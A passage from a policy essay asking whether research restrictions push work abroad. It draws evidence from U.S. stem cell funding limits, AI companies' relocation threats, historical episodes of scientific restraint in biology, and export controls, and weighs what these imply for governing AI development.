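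RNA interference may also be a poor comparison for stem cell research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) argues that any molecular biologist could take up RNA interference with ordinary skills, whereas embryonic stem cells were rare and difficult to keep alive. This explains why stem cell research grew more slowly everywhere, but not why it should have grown more slowly in the United States than abroad. A better reason for caution is that Americans wrote two thirds of the founding papers on RNA interference and less than a third of those on human embryonic stem cells, so they may have had a stronger start in RNA interference.

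The studies also count slightly different things. A scientist can cite Thomson's discovery without working with human embryonic cells, but Löser and colleagues counted only experiments that used them. They found that Americans led 41.2% of these experiments in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. In 2003, when the citation study found the largest loss, Americans led 14 of 31 experiments, or 45%. With so few experiments, a difference of two or three would noticeably change the result.

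A steady share may still mean a loss if it would otherwise have been higher. Löser and colleagues also looked at research on adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, a method that needs no embryos and was hardly regulated. Americans led 67% of that research in 2008 and 49% in 2011. The field was much newer, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the American share could have been higher than 41%.

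American research probably fell behind for two or three years and then recovered most or all of the loss. Any estimate of the loss relies on an imperfect comparison.

### How American scientists kept going

Furman and colleagues found that the 25 leading American universities had recovered to near the expected level after 2003, while other American institutions had still not fully recovered by 2007. Leading universities could replace federal money with donations. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Less famous universities that depended on federal grants had fewer alternatives.

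State governments also funded the research. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion over ten years, which made the state's new agency one of the largest funders of stem cell research in the world, according to *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research* (Lomax, Hall and Lo, 2007). By comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

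But state money arrived too late to start the recovery. Opponents challenged California's programme in court, and no state funded any projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, when American output had been recovering for over a year. Vakili and colleagues put the states' support in 2007 at $250 million, though Furman and colleagues report that states had by then turned only a limited part of their approved money into research grants.

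State funding did affect where the research took place. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005–2006, two that began in 2007–2008, and the rest. The three groups followed similar trends until about 2007. Output then rose steeply in the states that funded the work early and fell in those that never did. California produced 30% of American papers and Massachusetts 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, but that alone wouldn't explain why the trends separated only after the funding began.

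Scientists relied heavily on a few old stem cell lines that Bush's rules allowed. In Owen-Smith and McCormick's count, two thirds of the papers used the Wisconsin lines, and only 14% used or created lines that were not eligible for American federal money. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* reports that this preference was common in the United States and abroad and continued after Obama lifted the limit. So the restriction mattered less to the everyday work of most laboratories than one would expect from the political argument.

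The American restriction on funding human embryonic stem cell research mattered most for derivation, the creation of new cell lines, which the government refused to fund at all. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers by topic. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. Scientists could use approved lines to study how stem cells turn into other cells, and the American share of papers on that topic rose from 25% to 32% over the first two periods.

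This is good evidence that the policy reduced the research it was aimed at, even though the numbers are tiny. Americans contributed to only five derivation papers in 2002–2005, compared with the nine that a 25% share would have meant. The contrast between the two topics makes the result more convincing than the fall alone would be.

Four of those five papers had foreign co-authors. Over the whole period, 70% of American derivation papers did, compared with 37% of the papers on how stem cells turn into other cells. The partners tended to work in countries with more permissive laws. An American scientist who couldn't get federal money to create a cell line could help design an experiment and have a laboratory abroad do the restricted step.

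National totals don't show this kind of displacement. Moon and Cho, like Vakili and colleagues, credit a joint paper to every country involved, so the American total stays the same even if the embryo work has moved to Israel. Vakili and colleagues found signs of this displacement in the field as a whole. From 2002 to 2010, American embryonic stem cell researchers worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times as often for American researchers in the other two fields.

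### Countries with stricter rules

The United States restricted funding for embryonic stem cell research, but some countries restricted the research itself. Germany, for example, let scientists work on existing cell lines but forbade them to create new ones. In the table from Vakili and colleagues, restrictive countries produced 11% of embryonic stem cell papers but 28% of papers on other stem cells. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was about 60% smaller than their general strength in stem cell research would suggest. Permissive countries produced 54% of embryonic stem cell papers and 43% of papers on other stem cells.

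Shares always add up to 100%, so when one group does less research, the other groups' shares rise even if they do no more than before. The rise in the second group's share therefore doesn't show that research moved there from the first.

Suppose that, without restrictions, the world would have published 100 papers, divided in the same way as other stem cell research: 28 from restrictive countries, 43 from permissive ones and 29 from the United States. Restrictions cut the 28 to nine, and nobody elsewhere does extra work. The total falls to 81. The restrictive countries now have 11%, the permissive ones 53% and the United States 36%, which is almost exactly what Vakili and colleagues found. But if other countries had taken over all the lost work, the total would have stayed at 100 and the shares could have been the same. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the world lost about a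 fifth of its research or none.

The growth of the field doesn't settle the question either. Löser and colleagues counted 31 experimental papers from 2003 and almost 430 from 2011, but there might have been more without restrictions.

Furman and colleagues come closer to an answer because they compared stem cell research with RNA interference research by number of papers as well as by share. They found no significant change in stem cell research worldwide. Since their model treats American papers separately, this estimate mainly describes research abroad. If foreign scientists had taken over the work that Americans gave up, their output should have been higher than expected. It was 7% higher in 2002–2003, but the margin of error ranges from a fall of more than 40% to a doubling, so the result is consistent with both full displacement and none.

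Some evidence suggests that the American restriction encouraged other countries. Vakili and colleagues quote interviews by Dominique McMahon, who studied regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil. Several people in each country told her that the reluctance of the United States and others made the field strategic to enter. This suggests that some foreign research would not have happened without the restriction, but we can't tell how much from the interviews.

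Legal bans probably also don't explain the whole difference between restrictive and permissive countries. A country where many people object to embryo research may pass a strict law, and its scientists may also be less interested in the work and its funders less generous. Vakili and colleagues classify countries by cultural norms as well as law, and give each country one label for the whole period, even if its rules changed.

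Some labels are debatable. Japan counts as restrictive in their study but as permissive in Moon and Cho's. It produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers and 9% of those on other stem cells. Moving Japan to the permissive group shrinks that group's advantage from 11 percentage points to 6, but the restrictive group's share is still much smaller than expected, at 7% instead of 19%.

To attract research, a country needs people who can do the work as well as laws that allow it. China had permissive rules but produced a smaller share of the papers on embryonic stem cells (6%) than of those on other stem cells (11%). Israel produced 4% of the embryonic stem cell papers and 1% of the others. Its scientists had worked with Thomson from the beginning and written four of the 16 founding papers, so they had expertise that few others could match.

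Strict rules did not always stop the research from growing. Germany's output rose between 2007 and 2011, while Israel's and Singapore's hardly changed. German scientists, like Americans, contributed to derivation papers by working with foreign partners. Still, the restrictive countries' shortfall is large and appears consistently in both comparisons, so the restrictions probably caused a good part of it. Stricter rules seem to have reduced a country's own research far more than the American limit on funding did.

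### Whether scientists left

Research can also move when scientists do. In 2006, Aaron Levine, a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed American researchers about job offers, though this doesn't show how many of them moved. Stem cell scientists had received more offers than other medical researchers, and a third of the offers from within the United States came from California, according to Capitol Weekly's *study sees stem cell gold rush*. They also seemed to receive more offers from abroad, but there were too few of these to draw firm conclusions, according to the survey as quoted in BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*

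The addresses on scientists' papers show where they moved. American embryonic stem cell researchers who changed cities were somewhat more likely to go abroad in 2003, but the increase was not statistically significant and soon disappeared. The clearest change was within the country. The share of these movers who went to California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell back to about 7%. Most of those who wanted to leave a restrictive state apparently needed only to move to a more permissive one.

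Scientists say they prefer countries with permissive rules, but other ties limit where they would go. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports that, among American researchers, China appealed mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

People may also say that they would move and then stay. In a Dutch survey in *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, 46% of researchers who used animals said they would consider moving themselves or their research if their work were no longer allowed where they were, and another 23% answered "maybe". These answers concern a hypothetical ban and don't commit anyone to moving. Many of those who were unsure or would stay said they would work with institutes abroad instead. Part of the research would then move abroad while the researchers stayed, as with the American derivation papers.

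### What AI companies have threatened and done

AI companies' warnings that they will leave are even harder to take at face value, because a company may hope the warning will change the rule. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In September, the company announced an office in Dublin.

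That summer, more than 150 executives, including some from Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter warning that the Act could drive innovative companies out of Europe. Since the EU adopted the Act in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened more offices there, and the French developer Mistral, which had lobbied for lighter rules, has stayed in Paris. New offices are only weak evidence against the warnings, since a company can hire salespeople in Munich and keep its researchers in San Francisco.

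California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Leaving would therefore not have exempted a company that still wanted Californian customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

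A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their headquarters in California, which fits the evidence from environmental policy that modest compliance costs rarely cause firms to relocate.

A company's possible departure can also become part of a negotiation. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because its attorney general might block the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. When the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted a revised restructuring the following month, he announced that he had secured a commitment from OpenAI to stay.

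Some technology companies do move, but for other reasons. In July 2024, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas, and blamed a state law about schools and children's gender identity. A month later, he supported SB 1047. Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Observers mostly attributed the move to American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and the company's wish to reach foreign customers. Its move shows that a young AI company can change countries within months, but Manus had far fewer employees than a frontier developer, and it had no large training operation to relocate because it built its product on other companies' models.

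Companies have more often withheld or delayed products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator raised questions. Meta withheld from the EU some models that handle both images and text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the EU's competition law for the delay. These cases mainly concern privacy and competition rules, not AI safety. European customers went without a product for a while, but the companies didn't move any research.

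The location of training is harder to interpret. Companies based in California already train models elsewhere. xAI built its largest data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's partners built another in Abilene, Texas. Land, electricity and speed of construction are enough to explain these choices. If California passed a strict law and the next data centre opened in Texas, the law might not be the reason.

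There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters, research staff or training to another country to escape an AI safety law. Warnings that developers would leave have therefore been a poor guide to their behaviour so far, but the laws have been mild. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 limits the capability of the models a company may train. Such a limit would be closer to the restrictions some countries placed on stem cell research itself, and those countries had a much smaller share of the field than expected.

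The stem cell case also suggests that a government could easily miss research moving abroad. American scientists mostly stayed in the country and sent the restricted step to foreign partners. An AI company could similarly keep its staff in San Francisco and train its models in a foreign data centre, much as Chinese developers already rent chips abroad. The number of headquarters and employees at home would not change, so a government that wanted to measure displacement would need to know where its companies train their models.

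## When scientists and states restrained risky biology

Countries disagreed about embryonic stem cells from the start, so the American limit had little chance of slowing the field worldwide. Scientists or officials tried to restrain dangerous work more widely in four other areas of biology: recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms; inheritable changes to human embryos; experiments that make pathogens more dangerous; and mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

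These efforts had different aims. An effort to prevent a first attempt fails if a single laboratory goes ahead. An effort to prevent routine use can survive a violation. For example, a ban on a medical procedure still works reasonably well after one doctor breaks it, as long as clinics don't begin to offer it. If scientists only want to make the work safer, they succeed when the research continues with fewer accidents.

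### Recombinant DNA

In 1973, the Californian researchers Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some biologists worried that this might make a harmless gut bacterium dangerous. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Paul Berg of Stanford University brought together a small group in April 1974, including James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. The group's open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked colleagues to pause until an international conference had assessed the hazards.

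The letter covered only the experiments that worried the group most, such as making bacteria resistant to antibiotics they had not resisted before. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories, so we know only that no violation came to light.

Complying was fairly easy. Few laboratories had mastered the method, and Cohen and Boyer had both signed the letter. A scientist who broke the pause would have had to publish the results to gain anything from them, which would have revealed the violation to the colleagues who judged papers and grant applications. Little money was at stake either. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet, though it expected significant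 ones. The wait was also short, because the letter had asked for the conference to be held early the next year.

About 150 scientists from several countries and some lawyers met for the conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975. They replaced the pause, then seven months old, with precautions that depended on each experiment's estimated danger. A risky experiment might require a sealed laboratory, or bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The participants ruled out a few experiments altogether, but they mainly agreed on how to continue safely.

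The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound scientists who received federal money, but companies could choose whether to follow them. Boyer co-founded Genentech that year, and the company was soon racing university teams to produce human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines required the strictest containment for work with human genes, so in 1978 a Harvard team took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site with a suitable laboratory. Genentech produced human insulin first, using a gene it had built chemically, a method the guidelines restricted much less.

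The Harvard team moved its experiment abroad to comply with the rules, which is an unusual reason for moving research. Genentech's choice is more typical of what happens when a rule covers one method but not another. Neither case suggests that the guidelines stopped the technology or that anyone meant them to.

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special approval. Tests had suggested that the laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared, and nobody was known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism. Universities and companies also wanted looser rules, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the evidence.

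### Children with edited genes

The gene-editing method CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations, so scientists call this heritable editing. In March 2015, a group that included Berg urged scientists not to attempt it in patients. That December, a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese academies concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

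The scientists behind the call had much less control over this technology than Berg's group had over recombinant DNA. Many laboratories could use CRISPR, fertility clinics could implant an edited embryo, and the resulting pregnancy would look like any other. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans or the first pregnancy, but none had warned the public.

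Within three years, the call for restraint had failed to prevent a first case. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China's guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalties, so prosecutors relied on a more general offence. In 2021, an amendment to the criminal law made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with a sentence of up to seven years in the most serious cases.

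This case shows that China sometimes restrains its own scientists. But it is a weak guide to Chinese policy on AI, because edited babies offered the government no obvious military or economic advantage and the scandal embarrassed it abroad.

The effort to prevent routine use of embryo editing has gone better. There seems to have been no confirmed birth of an edited child since the third. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he doesn't appear to have gone ahead. Low demand probably helped. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so editing would offer them little more.

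Investors have nevertheless become interested. Undark (2026) describes an accelerating commercial push and names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as start-ups that hope to edit embryos. Preventive has raised about $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Standard (2025). Federal law prevents the American drug regulator from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo (Particle News), but American companies may still use private money to edit embryos in the laboratory.

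Preventive has been looking at countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Critics of domestic restrictions warn about this kind of search, and the company needs only one willing government. But Katherine Long, one of the reporters on the story, told KQED that she could not find out how the arrangement would work or whether the company would serve American clients. Preventive says it is not preparing to implant an edited embryo.

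The other two companies have closed. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes this to money problems and internal conflict, and does not mention legal pressure. Investors' patience may have mattered as much as the law, especially since the technology was far from ready for patients (Palmgren, 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*). If the technology improves and someone finds a profitable use for it, the restraint on routine use will be harder to maintain than it has been so far.

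### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which mutations would make them more dangerous, so that they can watch for those mutations in nature and prepare vaccines. People often call this gain-of-function research, although many experiments that give an organism a new function are harmless. News emerged in 2011 that a Dutch team and an American-Japanese team had produced bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. The following January, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It lasted a year, and then laboratories in countries with suitable rules resumed the work.

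In October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked scientists with existing funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH soon exempted some projects, including work on MERS in animals. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals case by case. By early 2019, it had approved new work by both teams behind the bird flu experiments.

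So the pause delayed those scientists without changing their minds. It also had some effect abroad, because the Dutch team depended partly on American money. But a laboratory with other funding could legally continue, even in the United States.

The best-known dispute about work that continued during the pause concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that sent some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016, NIH officials asked whether the pause covered the planned coronavirus experiments, decided that it didn't, and let them go ahead with conditions. Critics still dispute that decision. The grant began before the pause, so the case is not evidence that anyone moved research to China to escape it, but it does illustrate how much a pause depends on the officials who decide what it covers.

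Measuring displacement properly would require counting such experiments by country and year, as researchers have counted stem cell papers. This would be much harder because scientists disagree about which experiments belong in the category and often can't predict whether a change will make a virus more dangerous.

American policy changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A stricter review policy from 2024 was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House promised better enforcement and accused researchers of evading oversight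 through subjective readings of earlier policies.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. Reason (2025) reported in September that they had missed the deadline, and they finished more than ten months late. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the steps the agency took in the meantime, including instructions for terminating or suspending projects. Scientists therefore worked for over a year under a prohibition that had no final definition yet.

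In July 2026, the U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new policy considers an experiment's possible consequences, whereas earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens. For example, it bars federal funding for work likely to make a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine if this could seriously harm society. An independent body must review less clear-cut proposals. Such projects remain suspended until the review system is running, which may take until January 2027 or later.

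A university that violates the policy could lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. Universities that receive this funding must also report dangerous work that they pay for in other ways. But institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar safeguards, though the policy warns that not doing so might count against them if they later apply for federal money. A footnote acknowledges that Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research by American organisations.

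The policy calls for a worldwide end to dangerous gain-of-function research and forbids federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". These two goals partly conflict. A foreign laboratory that takes American money must accept American conditions and disclose what it is doing. If the United States withdraws the money, it stops paying for risky work there, but it also has less influence over that work and knows less about it.

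Restraint can also hurt the country that adopts it. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Disagreement over the value of the research makes restraint harder to sustain than in a field where nobody sees much benefit. A country that considers the research essential for its vaccines has a reason to continue even if it accepts that an accident would be terrible.

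### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to it. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns of potentially life-threatening infections in people, animals and plants, and says that most antibiotics would not work.

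No one has made a mirror bacterium, so these risks are extrapolations from what scientists know about natural bacteria. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, acknowledges that some of the risks could not be confirmed without creating one. The benefits look small. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without a mirror bacterium.

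In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries, including China and the United States, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists also published a 299-page technical report and asked funders not to support efforts to create them, according to AAI (2025), an association of immunologists.

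Some of them were giving up their own ambitions. In 2019, a workshop of about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation later funded a project on mirror cells. Kate Adamala, one of the project's four leaders, became the lead author of the warning, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

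The voluntary halt appears to have held. Scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a further statement against creating mirror life.

Official bodies have since gone further. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international safeguards well before anyone could create a mirror organism. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and can't receive federal money. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research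 that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. There was still no binding global ban in late 2026, and most of these measures do not cover private funding.

Scientists are also less united than the list of signatories suggests. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that 27% of participants polled at a biosafety meeting wanted to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. Many said they didn't know how risky mirror life would be, yet 80% thought governments should already be considering how to govern it. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, supported a cautious approach. But he told Chemistry World that he didn't expect anyone to build a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends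 panel of international experts*).

A more practical disagreement is over where research should stop. The UK Government's *Mirror life* describes a government roundtable whose participants wanted a clear distinction between individual mirror molecules and anything that can replicate itself. However, research on the molecules may gradually make a mirror organism easier to build. Some scientists would therefore forbid an intermediate step, making a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, while others worry that this would prevent useful research. Ordinary synthetic biology may also make a mirror organism easier to build. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations, although it was neither mirror-image nor fully alive.

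If the warnings are right, policy has to prevent the first attempt to create mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that containment and defence may become impossible once the first organism exists. They want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects another country of pursuing it, and to work openly with China, because an effort limited to allies could start the competition it was meant to avoid.

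This differs from Amodei's advice that democracies should slow AI only as far as their lead allows. If a mirror bacterium would endanger its creator as much as everyone else, a country has no reason to protect a lead in making one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. The argument is weaker if a government believes it could control a mirror organism and use it as a weapon, a motive Kalra and colleagues take seriously.

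The halt is only about two years old, and scientists expect that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. Scientists have so far given up a distant goal, and it may be harder to hold back when the goal is close and more people can reach it. The UN board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, warns that further progress could lower the cost and increase the range of actors who might try.

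### What made restraint last

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Pathogen research | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it? | A few laboratories at first | Many laboratories working with clinics | Many virology laboratories | Nobody yet |
| What did they gain? | Publications, later large profits | Fame, perhaps a fertility business | Publications and possible help with vaccines | Mostly prestige |
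| Could others see it? | Yes, once scientists published | Hardly, until someone announced a birth | Partly, through grants and papers | Probably, while the field is small |
| Who could punish it? | Funders and colleagues | Courts and medical regulators | Mainly funders | Mainly funders |
| How long did restraint last? | Seven months, then guidelines | Three years until the first births; no known routine use | Three years from 2014; again since 2025 | About two years so far |

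Lasting restraint depended more on whether the people with the necessary skills agreed with it than on strong penalties. Berg's group could not punish anyone, yet its pause held, whereas He Jiankui went ahead in a country that could and did imprison him. Such agreement becomes less likely as a method spreads, because the decision to use it then depends on the most optimistic or ambitious person who can.

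How much people stood to gain from the research also mattered. Scientists readily gave up mirror bacteria, which they saw little use for, but influenza researchers resumed experiments they considered valuable. When recombinant DNA became profitable, universities and companies pressed for looser rules, although new safety evidence also supported this.

Four cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not independent, because the later groups deliberately followed Asilomar's example. The cases are also famous partly because someone tried to hold back. A list like this may leave out technologies whose inventors never considered stopping, so it probably makes voluntary restraint look more common than it is.

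### Where the analogy with AI holds and fails

In his Mint column, Rahul Matthan lists five conditions that made the halt on mirror life work. Scientists agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers could be persuaded to stop. He argues that AI meets none of them, which would explain why developers ignored a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

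One success can't show that all five conditions are necessary. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research because they didn't know how dangerous it was, without first agreeing that the harm would be uncontainable. Matthan's point about size is also debatable, because although the wider AI community is enormous, only three companies compete at the frontier, fewer than the laboratories that could have broken the 1974 pause.

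He is right about the commercial reward, which is the largest difference. By late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in more revenue every three hours than Preventive has raised in total. Governments also expect military and economic benefits from AI, which they never expected from mirror bacteria. An AI developer that stops gives up a growing business, while Berg's colleagues gave up seven months of experiments that had no commercial use yet.

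In one respect, high capital costs make AI easier to restrain than gene editing. He Jiankui needed a laboratory and a fertility clinic, but training a frontier model takes a huge number of expensive chips. Very few organisations can therefore make the first attempt, and a government can identify them. This advantage applies mainly at the frontier, because older capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. High costs also make it harder for companies to stop, because they have to earn back what they have spent.

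Restraint that begins after the first success works much less well for open-weight AI than for embryo editing. Every further birth from an edited embryo requires another clinic, another patient and another doctor willing to break the rules. An open-weight model needs no such help to spread, so there may be only days between its release and routine use. Restraint after the first success would work least well for a mirror bacterium, which could copy itself without anyone's help.

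Mirror life is the more relevant precedent for AI systems that might cause irreversible harm, because people have to decide whether to build them before the first one exists. A society can tolerate some ordinary misuse, such as fraud, and try to limit how common it becomes. Asilomar's approach to safer work is the easiest to apply to AI. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, so that more capable models require stronger safeguards. Such a system can make development safer without slowing it down, just as the 1976 guidelines did not prevent a biotechnology industry from developing.

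It is less clear whether violations are easier to detect in AI than in biology. A data centre is much easier to find than an edited embryo, but finding it does not reveal what its chips are doing. Academic biologists had to publish their results to benefit from them, which helped colleagues notice violations, whereas an AI company can use an unpublished model to earn money or speed up its research. Scientists in 1974 could largely trust one another to reveal what they had done, but AI developers that agreed to hold back would need some way to check that the others were doing so.

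## What still reaches developers abroad

A government may control something a foreign laboratory needs, even if it can't inspect the laboratory. AI developers abroad need chips, benefit from access to leading models and want paying customers. The United States has the most influence over chips and leading models. The European Union has few developers of its own but about 450 million potential customers.

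### When the buyer can go elsewhere

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers. It hurts the foreign buyer only if the buyer has to go without. If another country sells something just as good, the seller mainly loses a customer. Under American regulations, an item has "foreign availability" if the target country can actually get something comparable from non-American sources, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A control can therefore still work when a foreign supplier exists, for example if a country needs 10,000 machines a year and the only non-American manufacturer makes 100.

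American export controls did not stop developers abroad from making strong encryption software. In the 1990s, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, usually of 40 bits, which kept foreign messages readable for American intelligence. In 1997, a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and his colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 22% more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 of them used strong methods. Some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software and wanted looser rules, but anyone could check the list of products. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

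In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They concluded that if Congress made American companies build in access for the police, criminals could easily switch to foreign products. About a third of the foreign products were open source, so a user could copy the code without buying anything.

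Both surveys count products rather than users, so they probably exaggerate how completely the controls failed. Millions of people abroad used whatever encryption came with their American web browser, and that encryption was weak for most of the 1990s. A control can affect such people for years even if a determined buyer gets round it in an afternoon, but AI developers are determined buyers.

Satellites are a harder case to judge. After two American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress required commercial satellites to be licensed as military goods from March 1999. The Economist reported in 2008 that the American share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from 83% in 1999 to 50%. Manufacturers blamed the new rules, which made sales slower and less certain, even to allied countries.

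The rules may not have caused most of that decline. The market for large communications satellites was so small that a few contracts could change a country's share by many percentage points. Demand also collapsed after the telecoms bust of 2001, European manufacturers had become stronger, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper when the rules were new. The American manufacturers' best evidence is a satellite that the French company Alcatel designed without any controlled American parts. China launched one in 2007, a sale no American company could have made. Even so, these satellites were less independent of American suppliers than their makers had advertised. One American supplier, Aeroflex, later paid a penalty for unlicensed exports that included parts for such satellites.

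### Chips have fewer suppliers

Advanced AI chips are much harder to replace. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC is their main manufacturer. To print the smallest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, two of them South Korean, supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. An input that developers need and only a few suppliers can provide is called a chokepoint.

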